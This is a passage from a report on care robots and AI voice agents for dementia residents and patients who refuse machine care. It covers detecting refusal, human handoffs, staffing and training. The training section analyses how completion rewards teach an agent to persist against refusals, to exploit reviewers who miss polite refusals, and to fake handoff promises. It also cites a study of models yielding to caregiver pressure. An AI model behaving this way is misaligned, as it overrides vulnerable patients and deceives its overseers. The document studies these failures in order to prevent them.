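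Suppose researchers approach 40 residents. Ten decline or have relatives who decline for them, and another ten push the robot away in the first session and drop out. Of the 20 who remain, 16 enjoy it. The researchers can truthfully report that 80% of participants liked the robot, although only 40% of the residents they approached did. Nobody should study the other 20 against their will, but researchers can report how many there were and what they did when they saw the robot.

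Staff can also leave out people who would have said yes. In one Canadian home, Hung and colleagues found that staff invited only English speakers to sessions with Paro. Mrs. Zhang, an 85-year-old who spoke Mandarin, used to watch from a distance and smile. When a researcher invited her over, she hugged and kissed the seal and told it about her white cat.

### Software that watches for distress

Staff can't watch every resident all the time, so they may want software to do it. Cameras can record facial expression, gaze and posture. Microphones pick up voice pitch and loudness, and wristbands measure movement, heart rate and sweating. Developers typically train the software on episodes that staff have labeled as agitation, and it then looks for similar patterns.

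The evidence from people with dementia is thin. A pilot study published by Spasojevic and colleagues in 2021 used wristbands to detect agitation in a specialized dementia unit, with 600 days of data from only 17 patients. In 2019, Taati and colleagues found that software for locating facial features was less accurate on older adults with dementia than on those without it. Newer software is probably more accurate, but suppliers should have to show this on residents like those the software will monitor.

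Agitation is also an unreliable sign of refusal. A resident's heart may race because she is frightened or because she is dancing. Parkinson's disease can make a face almost expressionless, and beta blockers, which are common heart medicines, keep the pulse down. Software will probably miss the same quiet refusals that staff miss.

A high accuracy figure can hide many missed refusals. Suppose residents refuse the robot in 100 of 1,000 sessions, half of them loudly and half quietly. The software catches 90% of the loud refusals and 20% of the quiet ones, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other sessions. It gets 910 of the 1,000 sessions right, so the supplier can advertise 91% accuracy. But it misses 45 of the 100 refusals, and 40 of those come from the residents least able to make themselves noticed.

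Even a more accurate monitoring system would have to watch a resident on camera to find out whether she objects to being watched. If she did object, it would already have recorded her, perhaps naked, since washing robots work in bathrooms.

Some signs of refusal can be detected with much less monitoring. A washing or lifting robot can measure the force on its joints and stop when someone pushes against it, without using a camera. This will miss a resident who freezes, but pushing away is one of the clearest forms of dissent. If a home does use cameras or wristbands, it should treat them as separate machines that a resident can refuse. A resident who pulls off her wristband is probably refusing it, though a researcher may record only missing data.

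When a resident first meets a robot, an aide who knows them is better than any of these methods at recognizing refusal. Software might be worth adding later as a second check for residents who have shown that they don't mind it, but the aide should not leave the room because the software is there.

### When the family and the patient disagree

Relatives often know things that staff can't see. A son may know that his mother has been afraid of cats since childhood, or that she goes quiet when she is enjoying herself. But relatives also have their own wishes. A daughter who feels guilty about rarely visiting may badly want the robot to succeed.

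Families tend to overestimate their legal authority. In England and Wales, a daughter can't consent to care on her mother's behalf just because she is next of kin. She needs a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, or a court has to appoint her as a deputy. Otherwise staff should consult her, if practicable, and then decide themselves. Even if she has authority, she should use it to decide whether staff may offer the robot, not whether they may continue while her mother pushes it away.

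The opposite conflict is just as likely. A son may find it degrading that his mother talks to a toy seal and ask staff to remove it, although she is visibly happy whenever she sees it. Her evident pleasure should count as much as dissent would, because respecting her will and preferences means protecting what she likes, even when it embarrasses her son.

Taking a robot away can also do harm. For *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots*, Ware, Rigaud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 professionals in and around Paris. One doctor warned that removing a robot could cause intense anxiety in some people, particularly those with psychotic disorders. Redmalm and colleagues describe a resident so attached to her robot dog that staff expected "chaos" if they took it away. When the dog got dirty, they quietly swapped it for an identical one.

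Families can now also ask an AI system for advice, and it will usually get only their side. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how such systems respond to pressure, using 450 simulated cases about older adults, children and animals. One AI model played the doctor or vet, and another played a caregiver, who in some versions kept asking for a clinically worse option. Among cases where the simulated doctor or vet first gave appropriate advice, the pressure raised the share that ended with inappropriate recommendations after five exchanges by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model.

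In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers had either the patient or her adult child ask for the worse option. This pressure raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that the models gave in to whoever was typing rather than siding with caregivers against patients. When the patient is a woman with advanced dementia, the person typing will nearly always be someone else.

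The models also seldom asked about the patient's preferences or suggested checking them. When caregivers pressed for the worse option, the models did so in 12.6% of the responses in which the advice first went wrong. Where the advice stayed appropriate throughout, they did so in 17.5% of final responses.

The size of the effect is uncertain because another AI model judged the conversations. On a matched set, two medical trainees found that pressure raised the failure rate by 20 and 17 points, while the AI judge's ratings showed a 47-point increase. None of the cases involved refusing a robot, but the weakness would matter in the same way if a daughter asked an app how to get her mother to accept a washing robot. A compliant app would offer tips on persuasion, whereas a better one would first ask what her mother does when the robot comes near and whether a person could wash her instead.

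Developers can't rely on an instruction to fix this. In the children's cases, Mishra and colleagues told the models to put appropriate care for the patient first. When caregivers with an assigned personality pressed for the worse option, this instruction lowered the failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An observation procedure

The following procedure is for introducing a robot to someone who can't reliably say yes or no. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its times and limits are judgments that a home can adjust.

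1. Learn what is normal for her. Before the robot arrives, an aide who knows her watches her for ten minutes on two ordinary days. The aide notes how she looks when she is content, tired or in pain, and what she does when a person offers her something she dislikes. Her family can add to the list. On the day itself, staff check that she isn't in pain, doesn't need the toilet and has her glasses and hearing aids.

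2. Keep the first meeting short. The aide puts the robot where she can see it, switched off and out of her lap, for about two minutes. If she seems comfortable, the aide switches it on for up to five minutes and stays beside her. A washing robot should touch only her hand or forearm on the first day, while she is fully dressed.

3. Stop at the first clear sign. Any item on the resistance scale is enough, and so is any sign of dislike from her own list. If she goes quiet or still in a way that isn't usual for her, the aide should stop as well, because a missed refusal is generally worse than an unnecessary stop. The aide moves the robot out of sight, stays with her and sees whether she settles. If she needed the care, a person gives it.

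4. Limit the retries. Staff don't try again that day. They can try twice more on other days, changing one thing each time, such as the sound, the time of day or the person beside her. Some people do come round. One man in the Danish home was startled when the robot cat first leaned back, and later laughed at the same movement. Ware and colleagues heard of people who had left a robot session in disgust and later wanted to come back. But if she cried, screamed or hit out the first time, staff shouldn't retry at all. After a third refusal, they should record a standing refusal and offer the robot again only if she approaches it herself.

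5. Write down what she did, not what it seemed to mean. "Pushed the cat off her lap twice, calmed down when Maria sat with her" is much more useful to the next shift than "agitated" or "didn't engage". The entry should include the date, which robot it was, whether the sound was on, who was there and what staff did next. Staff should record pleasure in the same detail, so that nobody takes away a robot she loves because one bad afternoon is the only thing in her file.

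## Handing the patient to a person

When a machine stops because a patient has refused it, somebody still has to finish the wash, the lift or the phone call. The Joint Commission (2017), which accredits US hospitals, defines a handoff as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility". It wrote this definition for human carers, but acceptance matters even more when the sender is software. A voice agent like Ana could transfer a call to an empty desk and log the transfer as complete, leaving nobody looking after the patient until someone picks up.

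### From the refusal to the takeover

Suppose Ana phones a woman who takes a blood thinner and is having a heart procedure the next morning. At 2:10 p.m., partway through the instructions, the woman says, "Get me a nurse." Ana should acknowledge this briefly, such as by saying "All right, I'll stop there", without asking why.

Ana should then tell her who is coming and when: "Maria, one of our nurses, will be with you in about four minutes." *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a paper on software agents that hand work to people, recommends telling users that a transfer is happening and why. This patient already knows why, so the expected wait is more useful to her. The estimate should be based on that afternoon's queue. If the wait is more than a few minutes, Ana should also offer a callback.

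How long a patient can safely wait depends on what the machine was doing. The woman on the phone can wait with the line open, as long as she can press a key for urgent help if she feels ill. A resident who has refused a washing robot may be wet and undressed even after the robot has reached a safe state. She needs a towel, a call bell, and somebody to reach her within a minute or two, and a care home shouldn't start the wash unless it can promise this.

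Maria also needs to know where Ana left off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things a software agent should pass on when it escalates a task: the original goal, the progress so far, the reason for escalating, a saved state from which the agent can resume, and suggested next steps, labeled as suggestions. Most of this suits a refusal well, but the saved state doesn't. It lets the software carry on once a human has given it guidance, and this patient wants the human to carry on instead. A useful note might read:

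> "The patient wants a person, not AI. She has a heart catheter procedure tomorrow and should arrive at 8 a.m. Ana gave her the arrival time. Someone still needs to go over fasting, blood thinners, and allergies with her. She has been waiting since 2:10."

Ana should leave the line only after Maria accepts the patient by pressing a button and greeting her by name. If nobody accepts within two minutes, the call should go to the next nurse and then to a supervisor. When a robot hands over the patient, the nurse can say "I've got her" before it moves away.

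Commercial products that hand a conversation from an AI to a person don't necessarily check that the person has understood the situation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three such products, from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, that pass on the conversation's history or an AI-written summary. None of these examples shows that the person understood what they received, so a hospital has to add that check itself.

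Finally, Maria records what the patient refused, who took over and when. She asks whether the patient also wants a person for future calls. If so, she enters a standing refusal.

### Lessons from doctors' handoffs

The best evidence that a good handoff protects patients comes from doctors changing shifts. In a structured handoff called I-PASS, the outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

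Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then measured errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first period. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The average handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

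The study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. But unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had healthier patients or recorded less. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, possibly by chance.

A hospital shouldn't expect the same improvement from giving Ana the I-PASS headings. The program also included a workshop, role-playing, a computer module, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign, and Starmer and colleagues couldn't tell which parts mattered most. The doctors were handing over patients on the same ward, whereas Maria may never have heard of this woman. The program also didn't significantly reduce medication errors, and medicines are a large part of what Ana discusses.

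Better handoffs don't always produce measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine handoff elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions didn't change significantly. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* adds that it is still unclear how well I-PASS lasts among more experienced doctors and in other settings.

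Repeating the main points back is probably the easiest part to borrow, and it may work even better here because the patient is on the line. Maria can say, "You're coming in at eight, and we still need to talk about food and your blood thinner. Is that right?" If the software misheard something, the patient can correct it at once.

### Three ways to transfer a patient

| Method | What happens | Most suitable for | Main risk |
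|---|---|---|---|
| Live introduction | The nurse learns the situation before she greets the patient | Physical care, distress or danger | The patient waits while the nurse catches up |
| Transfer without an introduction | The call rings at the nurse's desk and the patient explains | Simple questions, or a patient who wants to start afresh | She repeats herself, or nobody answers |
| Callback | A person phones at an agreed time | Questions that can wait | She misses the call |

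Nobody seems to have compared these methods for patients who refuse AI. The nearest guidance is the Joint Commission's advice to clinicians. ECRI's *Sentinel Event Alert Gives Eight Tips for High-Quality Handoffs* (2017) says clinicians shouldn't rely on electronic or paper communication alone, and should use the phone or video if they can't meet. This advice supports a live introduction whenever a robot has been touching the patient, with one staff member explaining the situation to another at the bedside.

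On the phone, a live introduction could mean that the patient has to listen to Ana brief the nurse just after refusing to talk to Ana. It seems better for Ana to send the note to Maria's screen, so that Maria can read it for ten seconds, join the call and introduce herself.

### Whether to pass on an AI-written summary

If AI writes that note, a patient who asked for no AI gets a nurse whose first impression of her came from AI. There is still a good argument for passing the note on. *Agentic Metacognition* says that users should never have to repeat themselves, and a tired patient who has already listed nine medicines may agree. If she has to list them again, she might also forget one.

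However, using AI to write a summary after the patient has refused means using it on her words again. The summary may also be wrong or leave out how she sounded. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied real follow-up calls that a voice agent made to eye patients. They looked for calls likely to contain frustration, including some in which patients said they didn't want an automated clinician. Across all the service's calls, about 59% of patients' replies were one or two words long.

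Human listeners judged 39 of the one-word replies in 30 calls to be frustrated. Working from transcripts, each of five AI models caught only three or four. In two of the calls, patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", and listeners heard frustration in only one. A summary based on the transcript would probably describe both patients the same way. Many frustrated patients never ask for a nurse, so a service that relies on transcripts to decide whom to transfer will miss some of them.

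A reasonable default is for the system to pass on a few facts in fixed fields, without an AI-written summary. The fields would cover the patient's name and number, the purpose of the call, which instructions she has heard, and any answers that affect her safety. Maria can then ask, "You told the system you're allergic to penicillin. Shall I keep that, or would you rather start again?"

AI filled in those fields too, but before she refused. If she had a standing refusal and Ana phoned her by mistake, Maria should get only what the clinic knew before the call. If the patient wants the summary, Maria can use it. In an emergency, the system should pass on anything that might help, marked as unchecked.

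### How many patients reach a person

Published figures on voice agents give only a rough idea of how many people a hospital needs to take calls, because they count different things. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues report figures from their employer, Hippocratic AI, in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). Between June and August 2025, calls that needed an immediate transfer to a human fell from 1.22% to 0.26% of connected calls. All escalations, including calls that a person needed to review within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% to 0.77%.

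Mukherjee and colleagues present this as progress, since unnecessary transfers can overwhelm staff. They report fewer mistakes about when to escalate, but they don't say how many patients asked for a person. The rate could fall because the system raised fewer false alarms or because it transferred fewer people who wanted a human. They also report that fewer than 3% of patients refused to engage with the AI at WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania and Maryland.

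Other services needed people much more often. *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling* (Kini, Vengrenyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes 806 calls to heart patients at Mount Sinai in New York. Staff took over on 98 calls (12.2%), and another 303 needed a short clarifying call. Only 295 needed no callback from a nurse. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* describes a Dutch study of calls after cataract surgery. The AI identified 41.4% of patients as having no clinical concerns, so more than half might still need a call from a clinician.

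*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) studies a Florida practice where AI answers every call, day and night. Callers can ask for a human at any point, and the practice says it honors these requests "without restriction". The paper doesn't report how many people asked or how long they waited. Reviewers estimated that 35% to 50% of calls need a person anyway.

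### A staffing example

Suppose a hospital's AI handles 2,000 calls in a ten-hour day and 6% of callers ask for a person. That makes 120 requests a day, or 12 an hour. If these conversations average 8 minutes, they take up 96 minutes of staff time an hour. Two staff have 120 minutes between them, so they could cover the average load.

In practice, calls bunch together. Call centers usually estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges. Let λ be the number of requests an hour (12), μ the number of calls one person can finish in an hour (7.5) and c the number of staff. Then a = λ/μ = 1.6 is the average number of staff who are busy. The chance that a caller has to wait is

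P = B / (S + B),

where B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k / k! for k from 0 to c − 1.

With two staff, S = 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and B = 1.28 × 2 / 0.4 = 6.4, so P = 6.4 / 9 = 0.71. The average wait, including people who don't wait, is P / (cμ − λ) = 0.71 / 3 hours, or about 14 minutes. The share who wait longer than t hours is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t). For 15 minutes, this is 0.71 × e^(−0.75), or about 34%.

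| Callers who ask for a person | Average call | Staff | Average wait | Wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 minutes | 2 | 14 minutes | 34% |
| 6% | 8 minutes | 3 | 1.6 minutes | 2% |
| 6% | 10 minutes | 2 | Queue never settles | Rises through the day |
| 6% | 10 minutes | 3 | 4.4 minutes | 10% |
| 12% | 8 minutes | 3 | Queue keeps growing | Rises through the day |
| 12% | 8 minutes | 4 | 6 minutes | 13% |
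| 12% | 8 minutes | 5 | 1.3 minutes | 1% |

With two staff, about 40 of the 120 callers wait longer than 15 minutes, the target that California's AB 1609 sets for large companies other than hospitals. With three staff, only two or three callers wait that long. The three would be busy with calls for just over half the day, and they can do other work between calls if they can drop it at once. If people took all 2,000 calls at 8 minutes each, they would need about 267 hours a day. The third person's ten hours are about 4% of the time the AI saves.

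The rows with ten-minute calls show what might happen if patients repeat their details because Maria has no summary. The two extra minutes per call would overwhelm a team of two, but a team of three could cope. A hospital that wants to respect a refusal of AI summaries therefore has to plan its staffing around longer calls.

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that their lengths vary randomly around the average, that staff take callers in order, and that nobody hangs up. Hospitals have busy periods, such as Monday mornings, when they need more staff than the daily average suggests. Many callers also hang up. Espinosa and colleagues cite research in which at least 60% of patients abandoned a call after more than a minute on hold. Recorded waits may then look short because the callers who would have waited longest have hung up. Managers should track how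 many callers hang up as well as how long callers wait.

### How handoffs fail

A long wait can put patients who refuse at a disadvantage. A patient who accepts Ana might take two minutes to book Thursday's last appointment, while one who asks for a person waits 14 minutes and finds it taken. The system should hold an appointment for the second patient from the moment she asks for a person, and base her place in the queue on that time too.

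A patient who misses a clinic's callback may also end up back with the AI if she rings a main number that forwards to it, as the Florida practice's does. The clinic should give her a direct number that people answer, or set the system to recognize her number and put her straight through to staff.

Sometimes a person answers but can't help. A receptionist can reschedule a patient's heart procedure but can't advise her about her blood thinner. If he takes the call and marks it as finished, the system will show a successful handoff although nobody has answered her question. He should tell her that he isn't a nurse, arrange for one to call by a stated time, and keep the case open until the nurse accepts it. When a patient refuses a lifting robot, the problem may be that only one nurse comes for a lift that takes two.

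### Nights, homes and rural areas

Handing a patient over is especially hard at night. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, a doctor on the night shift covers more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision. A patient who refuses a robot at night may therefore get someone who has less time and doesn't know her. Each shift needs a named person to take over after refusals, and a named backup. Before a robot starts any task at night, staff should check that the people on duty could finish it.

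At home, the person on duty is often a relative who is asleep. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, interviewed 14 people who care for or work with people with dementia, including four family carers. They asked about a robot that would notice when someone was confused about the time or place and try to help. Ten wanted the robot to involve a carer in some situations, such as when safety was at risk or the robot was uncertain. Six wanted prompt, direct notification, and one of them preferred a phone call because it would seem more urgent.

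They also wanted the robot to reduce carers' work. Eight participants said confusion was a particular problem at night, when few staff are on duty and family are away, and one family carer said "nights are the worst". A mental health practitioner thought it would be better for everyone if the robot could get someone back to bed without disturbing the carer. This would work only if the person accepted the robot. Akinrintoyo and Salomons didn't interview anyone with dementia, so their study doesn't show how people with dementia would feel about a robot that sends them back to bed.

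When someone refuses the robot at night, how quickly it alerts the family should depend on the danger. If a woman tells it to go away and goes back to sleep, a message to her daughter in the morning is enough. If she heads for the front door in her nightdress, the robot should phone her daughter at once, and a second person if the daughter doesn't answer. The family should agree in advance who takes which nights, because a robot that always wakes the same daughter may only exhaust her.

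Rural clinics can cover phone calls by sharing staff. Suppose four clinics each get three requests an hour to speak to a person, and each has one nurse on the phones. With 8-minute calls, the same formula gives an average wait of about 5 minutes, and 13% of callers wait over 15. If the clinics pool their calls and share three nurses, one fewer than before, the average wait falls to 1.6 minutes and 2% of callers wait over 15. But the nurse who answers may be 100 miles away and not know the patient or the local pharmacy, and she can't give physical help, such as getting a patient out of bed.

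### When no person is available

If nobody can take over, the system should say so plainly and not leave the patient on hold. For a call on a Sunday evening, it could say: "There's no nurse on duty now. A nurse can phone you at 8:15 tomorrow, or I can text you the instructions our nurses wrote. If you feel ill tonight, call 911." The clinic should have an on-call nurse, perhaps shared with other clinics, for patients who need the instructions before morning.

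The system can also mention once that Ana could finish the call, since some patients would rather hear from a machine tonight than wait for a person. But it shouldn't make Ana the only quick option when a text or leaflet would do.

Physical care leaves fewer alternatives. A resident might agree to wait until morning for a wash if staff make sure she is dry and comfortable, but staff can't help her get to the toilet by text message.

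## Training a system to withdraw

A nurse can take over only if the machine stops, and a model that correctly interprets "Get me a nurse" may still carry on. Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates different replies and training makes those that lead to high-scoring outcomes more likely. If the score depends on completing calls, training will discourage the model from stopping when a patient asks for a nurse.

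### How a model learns to carry on

Suppose a developer gives the voice agent Ana 1 point for a finished call and 0 for a handoff. When a patient refuses, Ana can transfer the call or say "This will only take a minute", which keeps 30% of such patients on the line to the end. Persisting scores 0.3 points on average and transferring scores 0, so training will make Ana persist more often, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

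The developer can add a penalty for persisting. If reviewers catch half of the cases in which Ana persists, and the developer deducts P points for each one caught, persisting earns an average of 0.3 − 0.5P points, which is negative only if P is above 0.6. In general, the penalty has to exceed the success rate of the persuasion divided by the share of cases that reviewers catch. If reviewers still catch half of the cases but a more persuasive model keeps 60% of patients on the line, the penalty has to exceed 1.2. If persuasion works 30% of the time but reviewers catch only one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 3.

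An average catch rate can also mislead. Suppose half the refusals are blunt and half are polite, and reviewers catch 90% of the blunt cases and 10% of the polite ones. The average is still 50%, so a penalty of 1 looks large enough. But persisting with a blunt patient earns 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, while persisting with a polite one earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A model that can distinguish the two will learn to withdraw from blunt patients and persist with polite ones.

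Ana can end up talking patients out of their refusals even without reinforcement learning, if the supplier tests two scripts and keeps the one with the higher containment rate. On a day with 2,000 calls and 120 requests for a person, honoring every request gives a containment rate of 94%. A script that talks 30% of those patients out of it keeps another 36 calls with Ana, which raises the rate to 95.8% and saves nearly five hours of staff time at 8 minutes a call. This would look like a better product to a manager. If the hospital pays per finished call, it pays the supplier extra for those 36. Hospitals should therefore pay as much for a proper handoff as for a finished call, and leave calls with a refusal out of the containment rate.

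Public tests for AI agents can have the same effect. The rules in *MM-tau-p²* (2026), a test for AI customer service agents, seem to treat transfer to a human as a last resort. That is reasonable in a test of whether an agent can solve problems. But a developer who trains a model to do well on such tests teaches it to avoid transfers, and it may keep avoiding them even when a patient asks for a nurse.

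### Handing off too much

A developer who worries only about mistakes will get a system that hands off too many calls. Suppose Ana earns 1 point for handling a call correctly, loses 5 for a mistake and gets 0 for a handoff. If Ana has an 80% chance of getting a call right, handling it earns 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 points on average, so handing it off is better. The same is true of any call that Ana has less than about an 83% chance of getting right.

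If 30% of the 2,000 calls are that hard, there would be 600 transfers in addition to the 120 refusals. At 8 minutes each over a ten-hour day, handling all 720 calls would keep nearly ten people busy without a break. Three could comfortably cover the refusals alone. Some of the extra transfers would be wise, since wrong advice about a blood thinner is worse than a wait. But the longer queue would delay patients who had refused the machine, and patients with slurred speech or strong accents would be transferred most often, including those who had chosen the machine.

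A better measure is whether the handoff was the right decision. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs, includes a check like this for customer service. One step checks whether the conversation warranted a transfer, another checks whether the agent's last reply made one, and the agent passes only if the two results match. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count as a transfer, and hospitals should adopt the same rule.

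However, the check covers only the text of the reply, and a statement that a human will be in touch counts. A model could learn to earn the point with a promise of a call that nobody has arranged. In patient care, the point should depend on the phone system's record that a nurse accepted the call.

A simple set of scores might be:

| | Ana hands off | Ana carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has refused | 1 | −8 |
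| The patient hasn't refused | 0 | 1 |

A missed refusal then scores nine points below the right decision and a false withdrawal one point below, which reproduces the earlier rule of stopping when the chance of refusal is above 10%. The scores are also fairly robust to reviewers missing refusals. Suppose reviewers score a call with an overlooked refusal as if the patient had never refused, and persuasion works 30% of the time. Handing off still earns more than persisting as long as reviewers recognize more than about 3% of refusals. They may well recognize fewer than that among the quietest refusals, so the training data has to include plenty of those.

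### Training cases that differ only in the refusal

If every refusal in the training data comes from an angry caller, the model may learn to detect anger. It would then transfer a man who is swearing about his knee and stay on the line with a woman who says "no, thank you". Paired cases help prevent this. The two cases in each pair are as alike as possible, except that the patient refuses in only one.

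| Situation | The patient doesn't refuse | The patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is explaining how to fast | "Can I get a coffee first?" Ana answers from the nurses' instructions | "Can I get a nurse first?" Ana stops and transfers her |
| Ana is offering an appointment | "I don't want the early one." Ana offers a later one | "I don't want a computer doing this." Ana stops and transfers him |
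| A robot is washing a resident's arm | "That's cold," and she holds out her other arm. The robot warms the water and goes on | "That's cold," and she pushes the robot away. The robot pulls back and calls a carer |
| Ana has finished half its questions | "You've been very kind. What's next?" Ana asks the next question | "You've been very kind, but I'll wait for Maria." Ana stops and transfers her |
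| A man with a sore knee is swearing | "This bloody knee. Carry on." Ana carries on | "This bloody machine. Clear off." Ana stops and offers a person |

The developer also needs sets of cases in which the refusal stays the same and everything else changes. The patient might be calm or furious, fluent or halting, and the call might concern parking or a heart procedure. The model should withdraw every time. If it withdraws from the parking call but argues about the heart procedure, it has learned to treat important calls as exceptions.

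Good examples of refusals are difficult to collect. Real calls are the most realistic source, but a patient who told Ana to go away can't be assumed to have agreed to let a company train Ana on the recording. Developers could instead pay volunteers, including people with dysarthria, dementia and strong accents, to act out refusals. For people with dementia, someone who knows them should check that they are happy to take part. Listeners should label the audio rather than transcripts, since Michael and colleagues found that transcripts hid most of the frustration in patients' one-word replies.

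### What each method can teach

The easiest method is to write a rule, such as "If a patient asks for a person, stop and transfer her. Don't ask why." The developer can put it in the instructions the model receives before every call, or use it in training to generate and grade practice replies. This method needs little data beyond the text and some test cases, and the developer can include exceptions and explain them, as with the man who has taken an overdose and needs the chatbot to stay until help arrives. Rules tend to fail when they conflict. If Ana's instructions also include "Complete the allergy checklist before ending the call" and don't establish which rule takes priority, a model whose training rewarded finishing tasks will probably continue the checklist instead of transferring the patient.

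Demonstrations are example conversations that the model learns to imitate. A few thousand might cover the main tasks and several ways of refusing each. They teach manner well, including how short a reply to a refusal should be, but the model also copies any bad habits they contain. Companies often train call center staff to keep customers from leaving, so recordings of experienced human agents may be full of "Before you go, can I just ask...". Flawless demonstrations don't show how to recover from a mistake, so the set also needs examples in which the agent asks a second unwanted question, then apologizes and stops.

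With preference comparisons, people choose the better of two replies to the same refusal, and the developer trains the model toward the kind of reply they chose. This can teach distinctions that are hard to put in a rule, such as the difference between "A nurse can be here in 20 minutes" and "The nurses are terribly busy today". If raters are asked which reply is nicer, they may choose the warmer and longer one, which keeps the patient on the phone. It would be better to ask which reply makes it easier for her to leave. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' study could spot pressure to stay when asked about it. The raters should include patients who dislike machines, because people who enjoy talking to Ana may not notice the pressure.

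Reinforcement learning with simulated patients lets a model practice whole conversations. A second model plays the patient, following a description of her personality, her illness and what she wants. Because the developer decides in advance whether the simulated patient will refuse, the scoring program can catch every refusal the model misses, however politely the patient puts it. In principle, this removes the model's incentive to persist with people whose refusals reviewers would overlook.

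Training a system to withdraw by using simulated patients works only if they refuse as real patients do. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested simulated customers in complaint conversations. People with at least two years' experience in service work rated 200 of the dialogues and gave them an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism. They gave a 4 or 5 in 94.8% of ratings for how the customer ended the conversation, and in 88.5% of ratings for how well the customer's replies fitted what the agent had just said. These results are encouraging, but a person with a complaint usually has a lot to say. A simulated patient who is supposed to be frightened and short of words may still explain her refusal in full sentences, and the model would then learn to honor articulate refusals but not necessarily terse ones.

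The remaining method is to put a stop mechanism outside the model, such as a phone key, a phrase list or a force sensor in a robot's arm. If it uses only simple signals, it needs no training examples, but the hospital still has to choose the phrases and the amount of force that trigger a stop and test them with patients. The mechanism can't teach the model anything, and it misses any refusal its designers didn't anticipate. But if the model can't delay or cancel the stop, the rewards used in training can't make the stop slower.

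### Experiments on transfer to a human

Several recent studies measure how AI agents hand work to people. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or remove a post. The models could act on their own prediction or escalate to a human. Wrong decisions and human time each had a cost, so a model should have escalated when the expected cost of an error exceeded the cost of a human's time. The models estimated their own accuracy poorly and escalated inconsistently, with some leaning toward escalating and others toward acting. Training them to reason explicitly about their uncertainty and the two costs made escalation more reliable.

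Replacing the model behind Ana may therefore change how readily it hands off, even if the voice and the instructions stay the same. But the models in this study escalated based on uncertainty about their own answers. A patient's refusal is unrelated to that uncertainty, so a model that has learned to escalate only when it might be wrong could reasonably treat "Get me a nurse" as irrelevant.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that bears on when an AI should hand a chat to a person. When human workers took over because the AI had reached its limits, service quality was statistically indistinguishable from that of chats people had handled throughout. When they took over because an algorithm had detected frustration or skepticism, the chats were longer and the results worse. Workers who stepped in on their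 own initiative, before the algorithm flagged a problem, could often still resolve the issue and partly repair the customer's mood. The frustrated customers may have had harder problems to begin with, which would explain some of the gap. The findings are still a good reason to train Ana to transfer patients when they first refuse, before they sound upset.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports better figures for an agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right help. More than 90% of its handoffs were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have. This suggests that current models can learn to hand people over selectively. The closest work on respecting a wish to leave is De Freitas and colleagues' audit of users' goodbyes to companion apps.

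None of these experiments tests patients' refusals directly. The customers wanted a refund or had a problem with an account, and the loan decisions involved no conversation with a customer. Applying the results to a woman who wants a nurse takes some guesswork.

### What developers' documents say

Hospitals and their suppliers often build on models from a few large developers, some of which publish descriptions of how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is to facilitate human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

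Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that suits refusals well. The model may help a user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. If Ana's model predicts that a patient will be glad tomorrow that she finished the call, it can mention the benefit once and must then let her leave. Mowshowitz also reports a new section that requires the model to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down.

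That section helps a patient less than it seems to, because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them. The company's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. Mowshowitz reports that this order is fundamentally unchanged. The patient on the phone is the user, and the hospital or its supplier is the developer. If the supplier tells the model to offer twice to continue before transferring anyone, the model will probably do so despite her request, unless a higher rule forbids it.

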